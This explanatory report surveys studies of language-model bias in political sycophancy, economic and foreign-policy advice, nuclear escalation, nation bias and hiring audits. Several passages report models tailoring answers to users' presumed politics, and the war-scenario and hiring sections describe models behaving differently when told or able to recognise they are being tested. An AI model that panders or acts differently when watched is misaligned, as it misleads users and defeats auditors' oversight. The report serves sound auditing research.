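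In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models played users with various political views and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

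### A user's group and a user's opinion

Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, separated the effect of a user's political group from that of the user's opinion on the question at hand. They asked 13 models to comment on 450 invented news items, each with evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning position. Some prompts described only the user's political group, using Pew's division of Americans into nine types. Some included only a first-person opinion on the news that gave no hint of the user's group, and others had both or neither. Three models scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

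The table shows the difference between a model's average shift when the information about the user was right-leaning and when it was left-leaning. A positive number means the model moved towards the user.

| Model | User's group only | User's opinion only |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi adapted strongly to the user's group but moved away from the user's stated opinion, so it would appear resistant in a sycophancy test that used only stated opinions. Across all 13 models, those that adapted more to the user's group tended to adapt less to the user's stated opinion, with a rank correlation of −0.76.

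When a prompt triggered both effects, the average shift was 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, which is less than the 6.6 to 10.5 points that the separate shifts add up to. When a user from the group Pew calls Committed Conservatives expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved almost seven points to the right. They followed the group's typical view rather than the opinion the user had just given, similar to how the salary advice applied group averages to individual women.

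Adaptation to the user's group may also be harder to notice. The judges found that 18 per cent of comments treated one position as the only defensible one when the prompt said nothing about the user. The share was 30 per cent when the prompt described only the user's group and 38 per cent when the user gave an opinion. The exact figures are uncertain because the judges' scores correlated at only 0.63 with human ratings on a sample of 100 comments, and two of the three judges were also among the models tested.

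### Do models adapt equally to both sides?

In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) simulated nearly 150,000 conversations in which a user argued with one of four open-weight Qwen and Llama models over five turns. The models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often than from right-leaning users, even when both defended the same position. For example, a left-leaning user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-leaning user because the state is overreaching. Left-leaning users also had an advantage when the researchers rebuilt 5,376 real online debates as conversations with a model. Further training on different political texts could largely erase or reverse this advantage.

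A model can move a long way towards conservatives when one asks and still agree with them less often than with progressives. Törnberg and Schimmel found a large effect of the conservative label, but they measured how far answers moved from a left-leaning starting point. In their results, models were closer to the opposing party on 14 to 43 per cent of items when a conservative asked, and on 7 to 15 per cent when a progressive did.

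### ChatGPT's memory before the midterms

These experiments gave models clearer political signals than most people give a chatbot. Princeton researchers tested real accounts for the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine used their own accounts to ask each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, which were not told which answers had used memory, rated the answers from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans).

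To allow for random variation, the researchers compared the gap between answers with and without memory to the gap between two answers without it. Memory widened the gap by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. Only 2 of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation, both with memory on.

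Individual answers sometimes changed much more. For example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy received an answer rated 0 without memory and one rated −3 with memory, which recommended the Democratic candidate.

The average effect is small, but it covers only what memory adds. Some participants may never have mentioned politics to ChatGPT, and a model can often see a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The researchers call the analysis preliminary and say the numbers may change. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections* that an MIT team studying how chatbots answer voters also thought it was too early to draw definitive conclusions about systemic bias.

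### Advice to officials

Two officials who ask the same model about the same policy can therefore receive advice that leans in different directions, for example if one mentions working for a conservative minister and the other uses the vocabulary of a progressive campaign. Each could mistake the answer for an independent second opinion, when it partly reflects what they told the model. None of these studies tested officials, and many used survey questions, so the size of the effect on a full policy briefing is unknown. A single default score for a model does not measure this effect, so Törnberg and Schimmel recommend that auditors repeat their questions with different askers.

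Rules against political bias may not cover a leaning that depends on who is asking. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* quotes US federal guidance that tells developers not to intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. An official who asks for the conservative case has clearly prompted a conservative answer, but it is much less clear that an official has prompted one when the model infers their political views from earlier conversations.

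## Which economic and foreign policies do models recommend?

Recommending a policy requires predicting its effects and deciding how much each one matters. A language model could lean in either step. In economics, researchers have tested the two steps separately. One experiment gave models the forecasts and measured how they weighed the effects, and another asked models to predict effects that economists had already measured.

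### How models weigh economic outcomes

In the conjoint experiment in *Left Leaning Models*, Maxim Chupilkin of Oxford had GPT-4o mini act as the official deciding on a proposal, such as a fiscal stimulus or a tariff cut. Each prompt listed staff forecasts for seven outcomes, and the model scored the proposal from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt).

Each of the seven outcomes had a low and a high version, which gave 2⁷ = 128 combinations for each of five policies, or 640 scenarios. Chupilkin ran each scenario 100 times, then used a regression to estimate each outcome's weight, which is the change in score when that outcome switched from low to high.

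| Outcome | Low version | High version | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Stays near 5% | Higher | −15.9 |
| Environmental harm | Emissions and pollution fall | They rise | −14.5 |
| Inequality (Gini coefficient, 0 to 100) | Falls by 2 points | Rises by 2 points | −14.3 |
| Financial risk | Banks stay stable | Bank stress is more likely | −12.7 |
| Public debt | Below 60% of GDP | 90% of GDP | −9.0 |
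| Inflation | Near 2% | 5% | −7.1 |
| Economic growth | 0.5 points above forecast | 2 points above forecast | +2.9 |

The weights give a predicted score for any proposal. The average score was 61.4 and each outcome was high in exactly half the scenarios, so a proposal that keeps every outcome low should score about 96.7. A deregulation package that raises growth, inequality and pollution but keeps the other outcomes low has a predicted score of 96.7 + 2.9 − 14.3 − 14.5 = 70.8. A spending package that raises inflation and public debt but leaves growth and the other outcomes low scores 96.7 − 7.1 − 9.0 = 80.6. The model would therefore recommend the spending package more strongly, by about ten points.

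The weights also depended on the role. When the model played a central bank governor, the penalty for high inflation was 12.9 points, compared with 5 to 6 points in the other roles. Chupilkin repeated the stimulus scenario with four other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Unemployment had the largest weight in all five models, ranging from 12 points for Haiku to 42 for Sonnet.

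### Are these weights left of centre?

Chupilkin concludes that some people may call this pattern left of centre, because employment, equality and the environment counted for more than growth, inflation and debt. However, the weights depend on how far apart the prompt's forecasts for each outcome are. The two growth forecasts differ by 1.5 percentage points and the two inflation forecasts by 3. Per percentage point, growth is worth about 2.0 points of score and inflation about 2.4, so most of the difference between their weights comes from the wider gap between the inflation forecasts.

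The choice of levels put growth at a disadvantage in another way. Even the low growth forecast beats the baseline, while inequality either improves or gets worse. A four-point swing in the Gini coefficient within two years would also be unusually large. The pollution forecasts include no numbers, so it is impossible to say how much growth the model would give up for a given cut in emissions.

Some of the weights also don't fit the label. Right-wing governments want low unemployment and stable banks too, and GPT-4o penalised high debt slightly more than high inequality. The experiment also didn't include human ministers or economists, who might have scored the same forecasts similarly. A stronger test would vary the size of each change, measure how much extra growth offsets a given rise in inequality, and give people the same choices.

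The experiment therefore shows that five models had similar priorities among these forecasts, but it is weak evidence that the priorities were left-wing. All five models are also several generations old.

### What models expect policies to do

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used published research as a factual baseline for judging models' predictions. The study started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Each finding has a cause, an outcome and a direction (positive, negative, no effect or mixed).

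Four language models then judged which direction a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect a finding to go. If the minimum wage rises, for example, the free-market supporter would expect employers to hire less, while the intervention supporter would expect employment to hold up. The two expectations differed on 1,056 findings. The published result matched one of them in 878 cases, the interventionist expectation in 507 and the free-market expectation in 371. Two economics professors reviewed a sample of 126 classifications; one accepted 94 per cent and the other 98 per cent.

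Lee and colleagues gave 20 models the background to each study and asked them to predict the direction of the effect. The accuracy gap is the share of correct answers when the intervention view was right, minus the share when the market view was right:

Δ = Acc(intervention) − Acc(market).

The gap was positive for 17 of the 20 models. It averaged 8.5 percentage points for closed models and 14.2 points for open-weight ones.

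| Model | Accuracy when the intervention view was right | Accuracy when the market view was right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.5% | 48.2% | +17.2 |
| Grok 3 mini | 81.1% | 64.4% | +16.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 |
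| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 |

With this many findings, the standard error of a single model's gap is about three points, so the slight advantage for the market view in both Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash could easily be chance. GPT-5.2's gap in the other direction is unlikely to be chance. Newer models tended to have smaller gaps, so results for GPT-4o mini are a poor guide to its successors.

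The gap was largest in healthcare, at 20.2 points, followed by welfare and redistribution at 14.7. It was only 1.0 point in trade, though that figure is based on 38 findings. A general sympathy for government would not obviously produce such uneven results.

The results of this test changed little with the wording of the prompt, unlike those of many political questionnaires. Across five other versions of the prompt, the average gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 13.1 and 14.6 for open ones.

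Lee and colleagues also checked whether the findings that supported the market view were harder to predict. GPT-5-mini rated the difficulty of each finding from 1 to 5, and the researchers matched findings from the two groups by difficulty and subfield. In the 352 matched pairs, the average gap across all 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. This check assumes that GPT-5-mini, one of the tested models, rated difficulty accurately.

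### Does the accuracy gap show a preference for intervention?

A model can be more accurate on one group of findings than on another even if its mistakes favour neither side. On average, the 20 models were right on 70.3 per cent of the 507 intervention findings and 59.8 per cent of the 371 market findings. That is about 151 errors in the first group and 149 in the second, so the error rate is higher for the market findings because there are fewer of them.

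A forecaster who was unsure, but knew that published findings supported the intervention view more often, would produce much the same result. Of the predictions that matched either view, 59.5 per cent matched the intervention view, compared with 57.7 per cent of the published findings. Matching by difficulty can't rule out this explanation, because it changes which findings are compared but not the predictions.

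A second measure by Lee and colleagues deals with this problem more directly. It takes the number of errors that lean towards intervention, subtracts the number that lean towards the market view, and divides the result by all errors. The average was +2.3 per cent for closed models and +7.3 per cent for open ones. Some models leaned much further towards intervention, including Qwen 3 8B at +16.9 per cent and Grok 3 mini at +14.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 leaned towards the market view, at −10.2 per cent.

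On average, closed models' errors are nearly balanced, but several individual models lean clearly to one side. The accuracy gap still matters to an analyst with a single question, because the models are less reliable when the market view is correct, and the analyst does not know in advance whether it is. Lee and colleagues also warn that journals may not publish a representative sample of true effects, which could bias the baseline.

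### When do models recommend war?

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) used the same kind of experiment to study military force, asking GPT-4o mini to play a leader deciding whether to invade another country. The five scenarios resembled recent conflicts and included a humanitarian intervention, a war over a sphere of influence and the defence of a partner. The average score was 35 out of 100, where 100 means "definitely invade".

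High domestic support raised the score by 26 points and a high chance of a quick victory raised it by 23. International condemnation lowered it by 9 points, military deaths by 8, economic damage by 7 and civilian deaths by 6. As in the economic experiment, the factors didn't all change by the same amount. Military deaths rose from at most 1,000 to at least 10,000, while civilian deaths rose from at most 5,000 to at least 10,000. This smaller increase may partly explain why civilian deaths had a small effect on the score.

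Models differed greatly in their overall scores for willingness to invade. In the sphere-of-influence scenario, GPT-4o averaged 2.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 39.1. Sonnet also gave lower scores when victory was more likely, while the other models gave higher ones.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a newer version of the experiment with 20 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. It labelled five factors "low" or "high", which avoids unequal numbers but doesn't specify how many deaths count as high. The average willingness to start a war was 20.7 out of 100. The chance of success had the largest effect in 17 models, and civilian deaths did in the other three. On average, civilian deaths now had the second-largest effect, ahead of domestic support.

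Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average score to 7.3. Every model's score fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 26.8 to nearly zero. Civilian deaths became the largest factor in 12 models, mainly because the chance of success and domestic support lost influence. On average, the models did not give clearly more weight to civilian deaths once Chupilkin allowed for the narrower range of scores.

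An official asking for advice would not normally include that sentence, so the higher scores probably better reflect ordinary use. If some models detect a test without being told, other audits may also understate how readily models recommend force. The sentence could also work as an instruction to consider human values, so the experiment does not show that the models were deceptive.

### Which countries do models advise to use force?

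The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, built a broader test with the company Scale AI. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. Experts wrote 400 scenarios about unnamed states, and the researchers then inserted real countries. In one scenario, a state considers a border treaty unfair and must either accept it or send troops into the disputed area.

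CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* reports that, of the seven models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force in about 17 per cent of the two-option escalation scenarios and Llama 3.1 8B in about 45 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro all recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States or Britain, but no model did so when advising China, Russia or India.

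The number of options made a large difference. When the researchers added a middle option, usually a threat or show of force, Gemini mostly chose it and no longer ranked among the most escalatory models.

CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* added DeepSeek-V3, which was about as escalatory as Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B. All the models gave more hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China. CSIS points out that Qwen2 and DeepSeek are both Chinese, but Gemini and Llama are American, so the vendor's country does not explain the pattern.

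The rates may be higher for Western countries because models treat Western force as more legitimate, or because they predict what governments with large militaries tend to do. The scenarios also differed somewhat between countries, although the results were mostly the same when Jensen and colleagues used only scenarios that all five main countries shared. The scenarios have no correct answers, so the test can show that advice depends on the country but not whether it should.

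### Nuclear threats

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a later test by the same institutions, covers newer models. It put 151 scenarios to eight models, five times each, with different states in the leading role and the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

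The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7. Both models are Chinese, which is further evidence against a simple national divide. Almost all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation more often than any other model, in 58 per cent of answers, but it also had the highest rate of actual nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent.

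Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect a stereotype or a reasonable judgement that a state with weaker conventional forces depends more on nuclear threats. Jensen and colleagues note that their design cannot distinguish appropriate differences from inappropriate ones.

The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear recommendations from three models.

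Nuclear threats were much more common when models played against each other. In the simulated crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), both sides sent nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations, in 95 per cent of games. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in fewer games, and full nuclear war was rare. The losing side never chose even a symbolic concession.

The 95 per cent and the 8 to 23 per cent are not comparable, because a game gives each side many chances to make a threat. For example, a player with an independent 10 per cent chance of threatening nuclear force on each turn would do so at least once in 88 per cent of 20-turn games. The games also include an opponent who responds, unlike the single questions.

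### Do models judge countries by the same standard?

Models may also describe a country's behaviour inaccurately, which would affect advice on dealing with it. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, used the voting records of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council as a baseline. They argue that an unbiased model should reproduce each country's actual record, because treating all countries as identical would be unrealistic.

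In one test, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 22B and Qwen3 30B voted on 66 failed draft resolutions as a representative of each country. A model's score rose when it voted for a draft the country had opposed and fell when it voted against one the country had supported. In this and four other tests, the models tended to present the United States, Britain and France as more supportive than their baselines, and China and Russia as more opposed.

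In one test, Choi and colleagues falsely told the models that an adopted resolution had been vetoed and asked which country had most likely cast the veto. The models mostly named Russia. None of the five permanent members had voted against these resolutions, but Russia, including the Soviet Union before it, has cast more vetoes than any other member, so it was a sensible guess. The simulated votes are better evidence because each can be compared with a real vote.

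*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses equal treatment as its baseline. It tests models on scenarios about possible violations of international law and swaps the countries involved. In one pair, the first version has Russian forces bomb an apartment building and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians, and the second has Ukrainian forces do the same to Russians. The models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity or argue for one side. The scenarios are set in the future and the facts are identical, so a country's real conduct should not affect the legal analysis.

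The study covered seven open-weight models and 5,600 pairs of prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers in each pair and scored how much they differed in wording, severity, argument, legal standards and blame, for a total between 0 and 15. For countries in conflict or political tension, the average ranged from 2.87 for GPT-OSS-120B to 4.96 for Qwen3.5-122B. Every model scored lower on control pairs, which used invented countries or real ones without a recent conflict. The drop ranged from 0.50 points for Gemma 4 31B to 2.11 for Qwen3.5-122B.

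When Abboud and colleagues swapped the countries in a scenario, the two answers differed by 3.78 points on average. When they changed only the opening line of the prompt in the same scenarios, the answers still differed by 2.54 points. The country swap therefore accounts for about 1.24 points, less than half of the total score.

Refusals explain part of the rest. In 22 per cent of the pairs about countries in conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise of only one version, for example by saying that the events had not happened. Its score fell by about one point when the prompt told it to accept the stated facts. GPT-OSS-120B scored low partly because it often refused both versions, which is even-handed but of little use to someone who needs an analysis. The user's stated nationality had only a small effect, on average, on which country the answers favoured.

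The judge also recorded which country the answers favored when they differed. The clearest results are below, along with a smaller check in which the researchers hid the countries' names from the judge.

| Countries | Favoured more often | All pairs with a direction | Smaller check, names visible | Smaller check, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran and Israel | Israel | 89% | 87% | 64% |
| North and South Korea | South Korea | 89% | 84% | 65% |
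| Russia and Ukraine | Ukraine | 86% | 82% | 72% |
| China and the United States | United States | 76% | 79% | 54% |

Hiding the names weakened all four results. Each share in the last column is based on only 28 to 32 pairs, and only Ukraine's is more than two standard errors above an even split. The judge's own bias about the countries may have affected how it assessed the answers, or it may have needed the names to detect real differences. Abboud and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations. The overall scores hardly changed when the names were hidden, so the evidence that models treat countries unevenly is stronger than the evidence about which countries they favour.

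## Which job candidates do models favour?

Economists were studying how people judge job applications by changing only the applicant's name long before auditors ran similar tests on models with the countries in war scenarios. Hiring audits can therefore compare models with people who judged the same kind of documents, which was not possible for most of the economic and foreign policy scenarios.

### How employers treat identical résumés

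For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2003), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, giving each a name that sounded either White or African American. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks. According to NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, applicants with White-sounding names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African American-sounding names needed to send about 15. A White-sounding name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience.

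Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, and employers contacted 24 per cent of the applicants within 30 days. The callback gap, the percentage-point difference between the shares of two groups that reach the next stage, was 2.1 points in favour of White names. Men and women did equally well on average.

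Companies differed widely. The fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. On gender, some firms favoured men and others favoured women, and the two roughly cancelled out. An applicant rejected by a biased firm can still try a fairer one, but this helps little if both firms screen with the same model.

### Fourteen models as hiring managers

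Gao, Jiang and Yan adapted this design to language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026). That month, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

The study used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and four pairs of candidate profiles for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Fourteen models, run at temperature zero, played a hiring manager who saw one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether to offer a telephone interview. The prompt gave the employer, job title, location and date, but no description of the work.

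The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94 per cent of pairs. In 953 pairs it said yes only to the candidate with the White name, and in 443 only to the one with the Black name. The callback gap is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

To check whether chance could explain this, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the 1,396 pairs with different answers. If race made no difference, each group of names should win about half of them, or 698. With b and c for the two counts, the test statistic is

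χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

Any value above 3.84 is statistically significant, and a value of 186 would almost never occur by chance. The four pairs for each job are related, but the result held when the researchers treated each advertisement as a single observation.

Gao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo's gap in callback rates between White and Black names as larger than the gap among human employers, which they put at 1.6 percentage points. Kline and colleagues' main figure for employers is 2.1 points, so the model and the employers had about the same gap. The comparison also depends on the overall callback rate. GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to 91 per cent of applicants, far more than the employers did, so its gap equals about 2 per cent of the callback rate for Black names, compared with 9 per cent for the employers. But it rejected roughly 10 per cent of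 applicants with Black names and 8 per cent of those with White names, so a Black name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter.

The table shows nine of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured White names or men, and a negative gap means it favoured Black names or women. The gender results come from a second set of 48,048 pairs and 13 models. The last column shows how often only one candidate in a Black–White pair got a yes.

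| Model | Callback rate (race test) | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Race pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
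| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast also leaned towards Black names, but their gaps were small enough to be chance, given the number of models tested. The other four showed no reliable gap. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender test favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini did not lean either way on race or gender.

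An applicant can lose an interview over a name even when a model's average gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, a larger share than GPT-3.5-turbo, but these pairs split almost evenly, 871 to 904. Some of the differences may be random, since not every model is perfectly repeatable at temperature zero. Others may come from individual names, as with Greg Baker in the experiment on pain.

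Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, studied nearly a million résumé summaries by four models. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same when the candidate's name changed, but the evaluative language varied subtly, mostly at the extremes. In a simulation where a model made hiring decisions from the summaries, this variation made decisions less stable for everyone instead of consistently harming one group. The researchers warn that conventional fairness audits might miss such an effect.

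### Did the leaning really reverse?

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models, probably because of changes in post-training. However, their evidence for a reversal depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, their only model from before 2024, and other audits of GPT-3.5 found the opposite leaning.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, an early version of the Wharton experiments, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used real applications from 801 candidates for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They changed names, titles and pronouns to suggest a different race or gender. Eight models then read each résumé and interview transcript, summarised the candidate's qualifications and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately above men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates above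 White ones.

The disparities for GPT-3.5 were about average for the group. They persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. GPT-3.5 favoured White names and men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a one-word answer about a short profile, although the two teams may have used different versions.

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, also tested older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Mistral and three sizes of Llama 2. They gave the models 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns. Overall, the models were 14 per cent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. When asked in a separate prompt what to pay the candidate, most of the models offered women less, though the gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries.

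In newer audits, Llama 3.3 70B also called back slightly more women than men (Gao and colleagues) but set higher salary targets for men (Born and colleagues). A model's leaning in hiring therefore doesn't reliably predict its leaning on pay.

Gao and colleagues gave all 14 models the same prompt, so the difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and its successors is real for that task. But the result from GPT-3.5-turbo is weak evidence that models from 2023 generally favoured White men, because it comes from only one model. The evidence on later models is much broader, covering 13 models from eight vendors, none of which showed a significant gap in favour of White names or men.

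### Choosing between two candidates

Models show a larger leaning when they compare applicants with each other, as employers often do. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a job description and two CVs from the same profession. One CV had a man's name and the other a woman's. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so any difference in quality between the CVs would help men and women equally.

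Across 70 professions and 30,690 valid choices, the 22 models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time, and each model significantly favoured women. The models favoured women in every profession, though the result for carpenters could be chance, and the preference tended to be larger in professions that already employ more women. When the CVs also stated the candidate's gender, women's share rose to 58.9 per cent. Replacing the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and alternating which label stood for the man, removed the preference.

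The order of the CVs had a larger effect than the names. The models chose the first candidate 63.5 per cent of the time, and only one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, tended to choose the second. These two overall figures show how order and gender combined. Let p be the percentage of choices that went to the woman when she came first, and q the percentage when she came second. Each order made up half of the trials, so

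(p + q) / 2 = 56.9 and (p + 100 − q) / 2 = 63.5,

which gives p = 70.4 and q = 43.4. A woman in second place lost to the man more often than not. An auditor who always listed the man first would have concluded that these models favour men.

Rozado also had the models score each CV on its own, from 1 to 10. Women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no individual model had a significant gap. The two results are compatible, because a model that rates one CV at 8.01 and another at 8.00 may pick the first every time if it has to choose between them.

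Language models wrote the CVs, and those in each pair were similar in quality. Gender probably matters less in a real applicant pool, where some applicants are much better qualified than others. A final shortlist is closer to Rozado's experiment, so a small leaning towards one gender could decide who gets the job if the recruiter follows the model's recommendation.

### Why do hiring audits disagree?

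Two audits from September 2026 tested how much of the disagreement comes from the format of the question. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 résumés without names for professional jobs in Sydney. The résumés differed only in a final section on community work and interests, which hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine open-weight models compared the résumés in pairs. One group of prompts forbade ties, and the others allowed them.

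When the models had to choose between résumés, they overwhelmingly picked the first one, and candidates from minority backgrounds appeared to be at a large disadvantage, with a selection rate 0.39 times that of Anglo candidates. In the United States, the "four-fifths rule" treats a ratio of 0.8 or lower as a warning sign of discrimination, so an auditor could have reported a severe problem. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94 per cent of comparisons, and the apparent disadvantage disappeared. When the models scored candidates one at a time, the scores of minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale.

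Chen and Xiao's result suggests that Rozado's figure of 56.9 per cent would be smaller if the models could have called a tie. The figure still matters because an employer with one vacancy has to choose someone, and a model that breaks near-ties in favour of women will affect who gets the job.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) compared three formats for judging applicants in five newer models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time with ties allowed. The applications were for jobs, loans and emergency medical care. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race and gender was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, Black candidates scored 0.047 points higher than White candidates. Acceptance rates for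 the two groups differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error excludes gaps larger than about half a percentage point.

These results are more consistent with Gao and colleagues' than they may appear. Both teams tested Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found a significant gap of 1.04 points in favour of Black names, while Vohra and Ravikiran found a slight tilt in the same direction, too small to rule out chance. Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs, enough to detect a leaning that Vohra and Ravikiran might miss with 480 ratings per model.

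The order in which applicants were listed mattered in the new models too. When the models ranked four applicants with different qualifications, the first on the list gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race or gender in the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, though the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

Models may also recognise that they are being audited. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their earlier requests and asked what those requests had been for. When a request had contained four applications that were identical except for the names, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. That fell to 2 per cent when the applications also differed in quality, and to zero when there was only one application. A model that recognises a test might hide a preference, much as the models in Chupilkin's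 war scenarios became less willing to invade when told they were being tested.

The rankings do not show that this happened. Models always gave otherwise identical applications equal ranks, including when the one difference was a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties were not specific to race. Recognition also seems unlikely to explain Gao and colleagues' results, since their models saw one application at a time.

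Some differences between audits come from design mistakes. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, Black candidates seemed to score 0.32 points lower after the researchers reworded the instructions, but the schedule had accidentally given those candidates weaker applications. When the researchers compared candidates with the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

The same ratings could also favour different groups depending on the pass mark an employer sets. Before changing any names, Gaebler and colleagues looked at GPT-3.5's ratings of the real teaching applicants. More Black and Hispanic than White applicants received the top rating of 5, but more White applicants received at least a 4, and almost equal shares received at least a 3. These differences were imprecise and may reflect differences in the applicants' qualifications.

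### Text-matching systems and job advertisements

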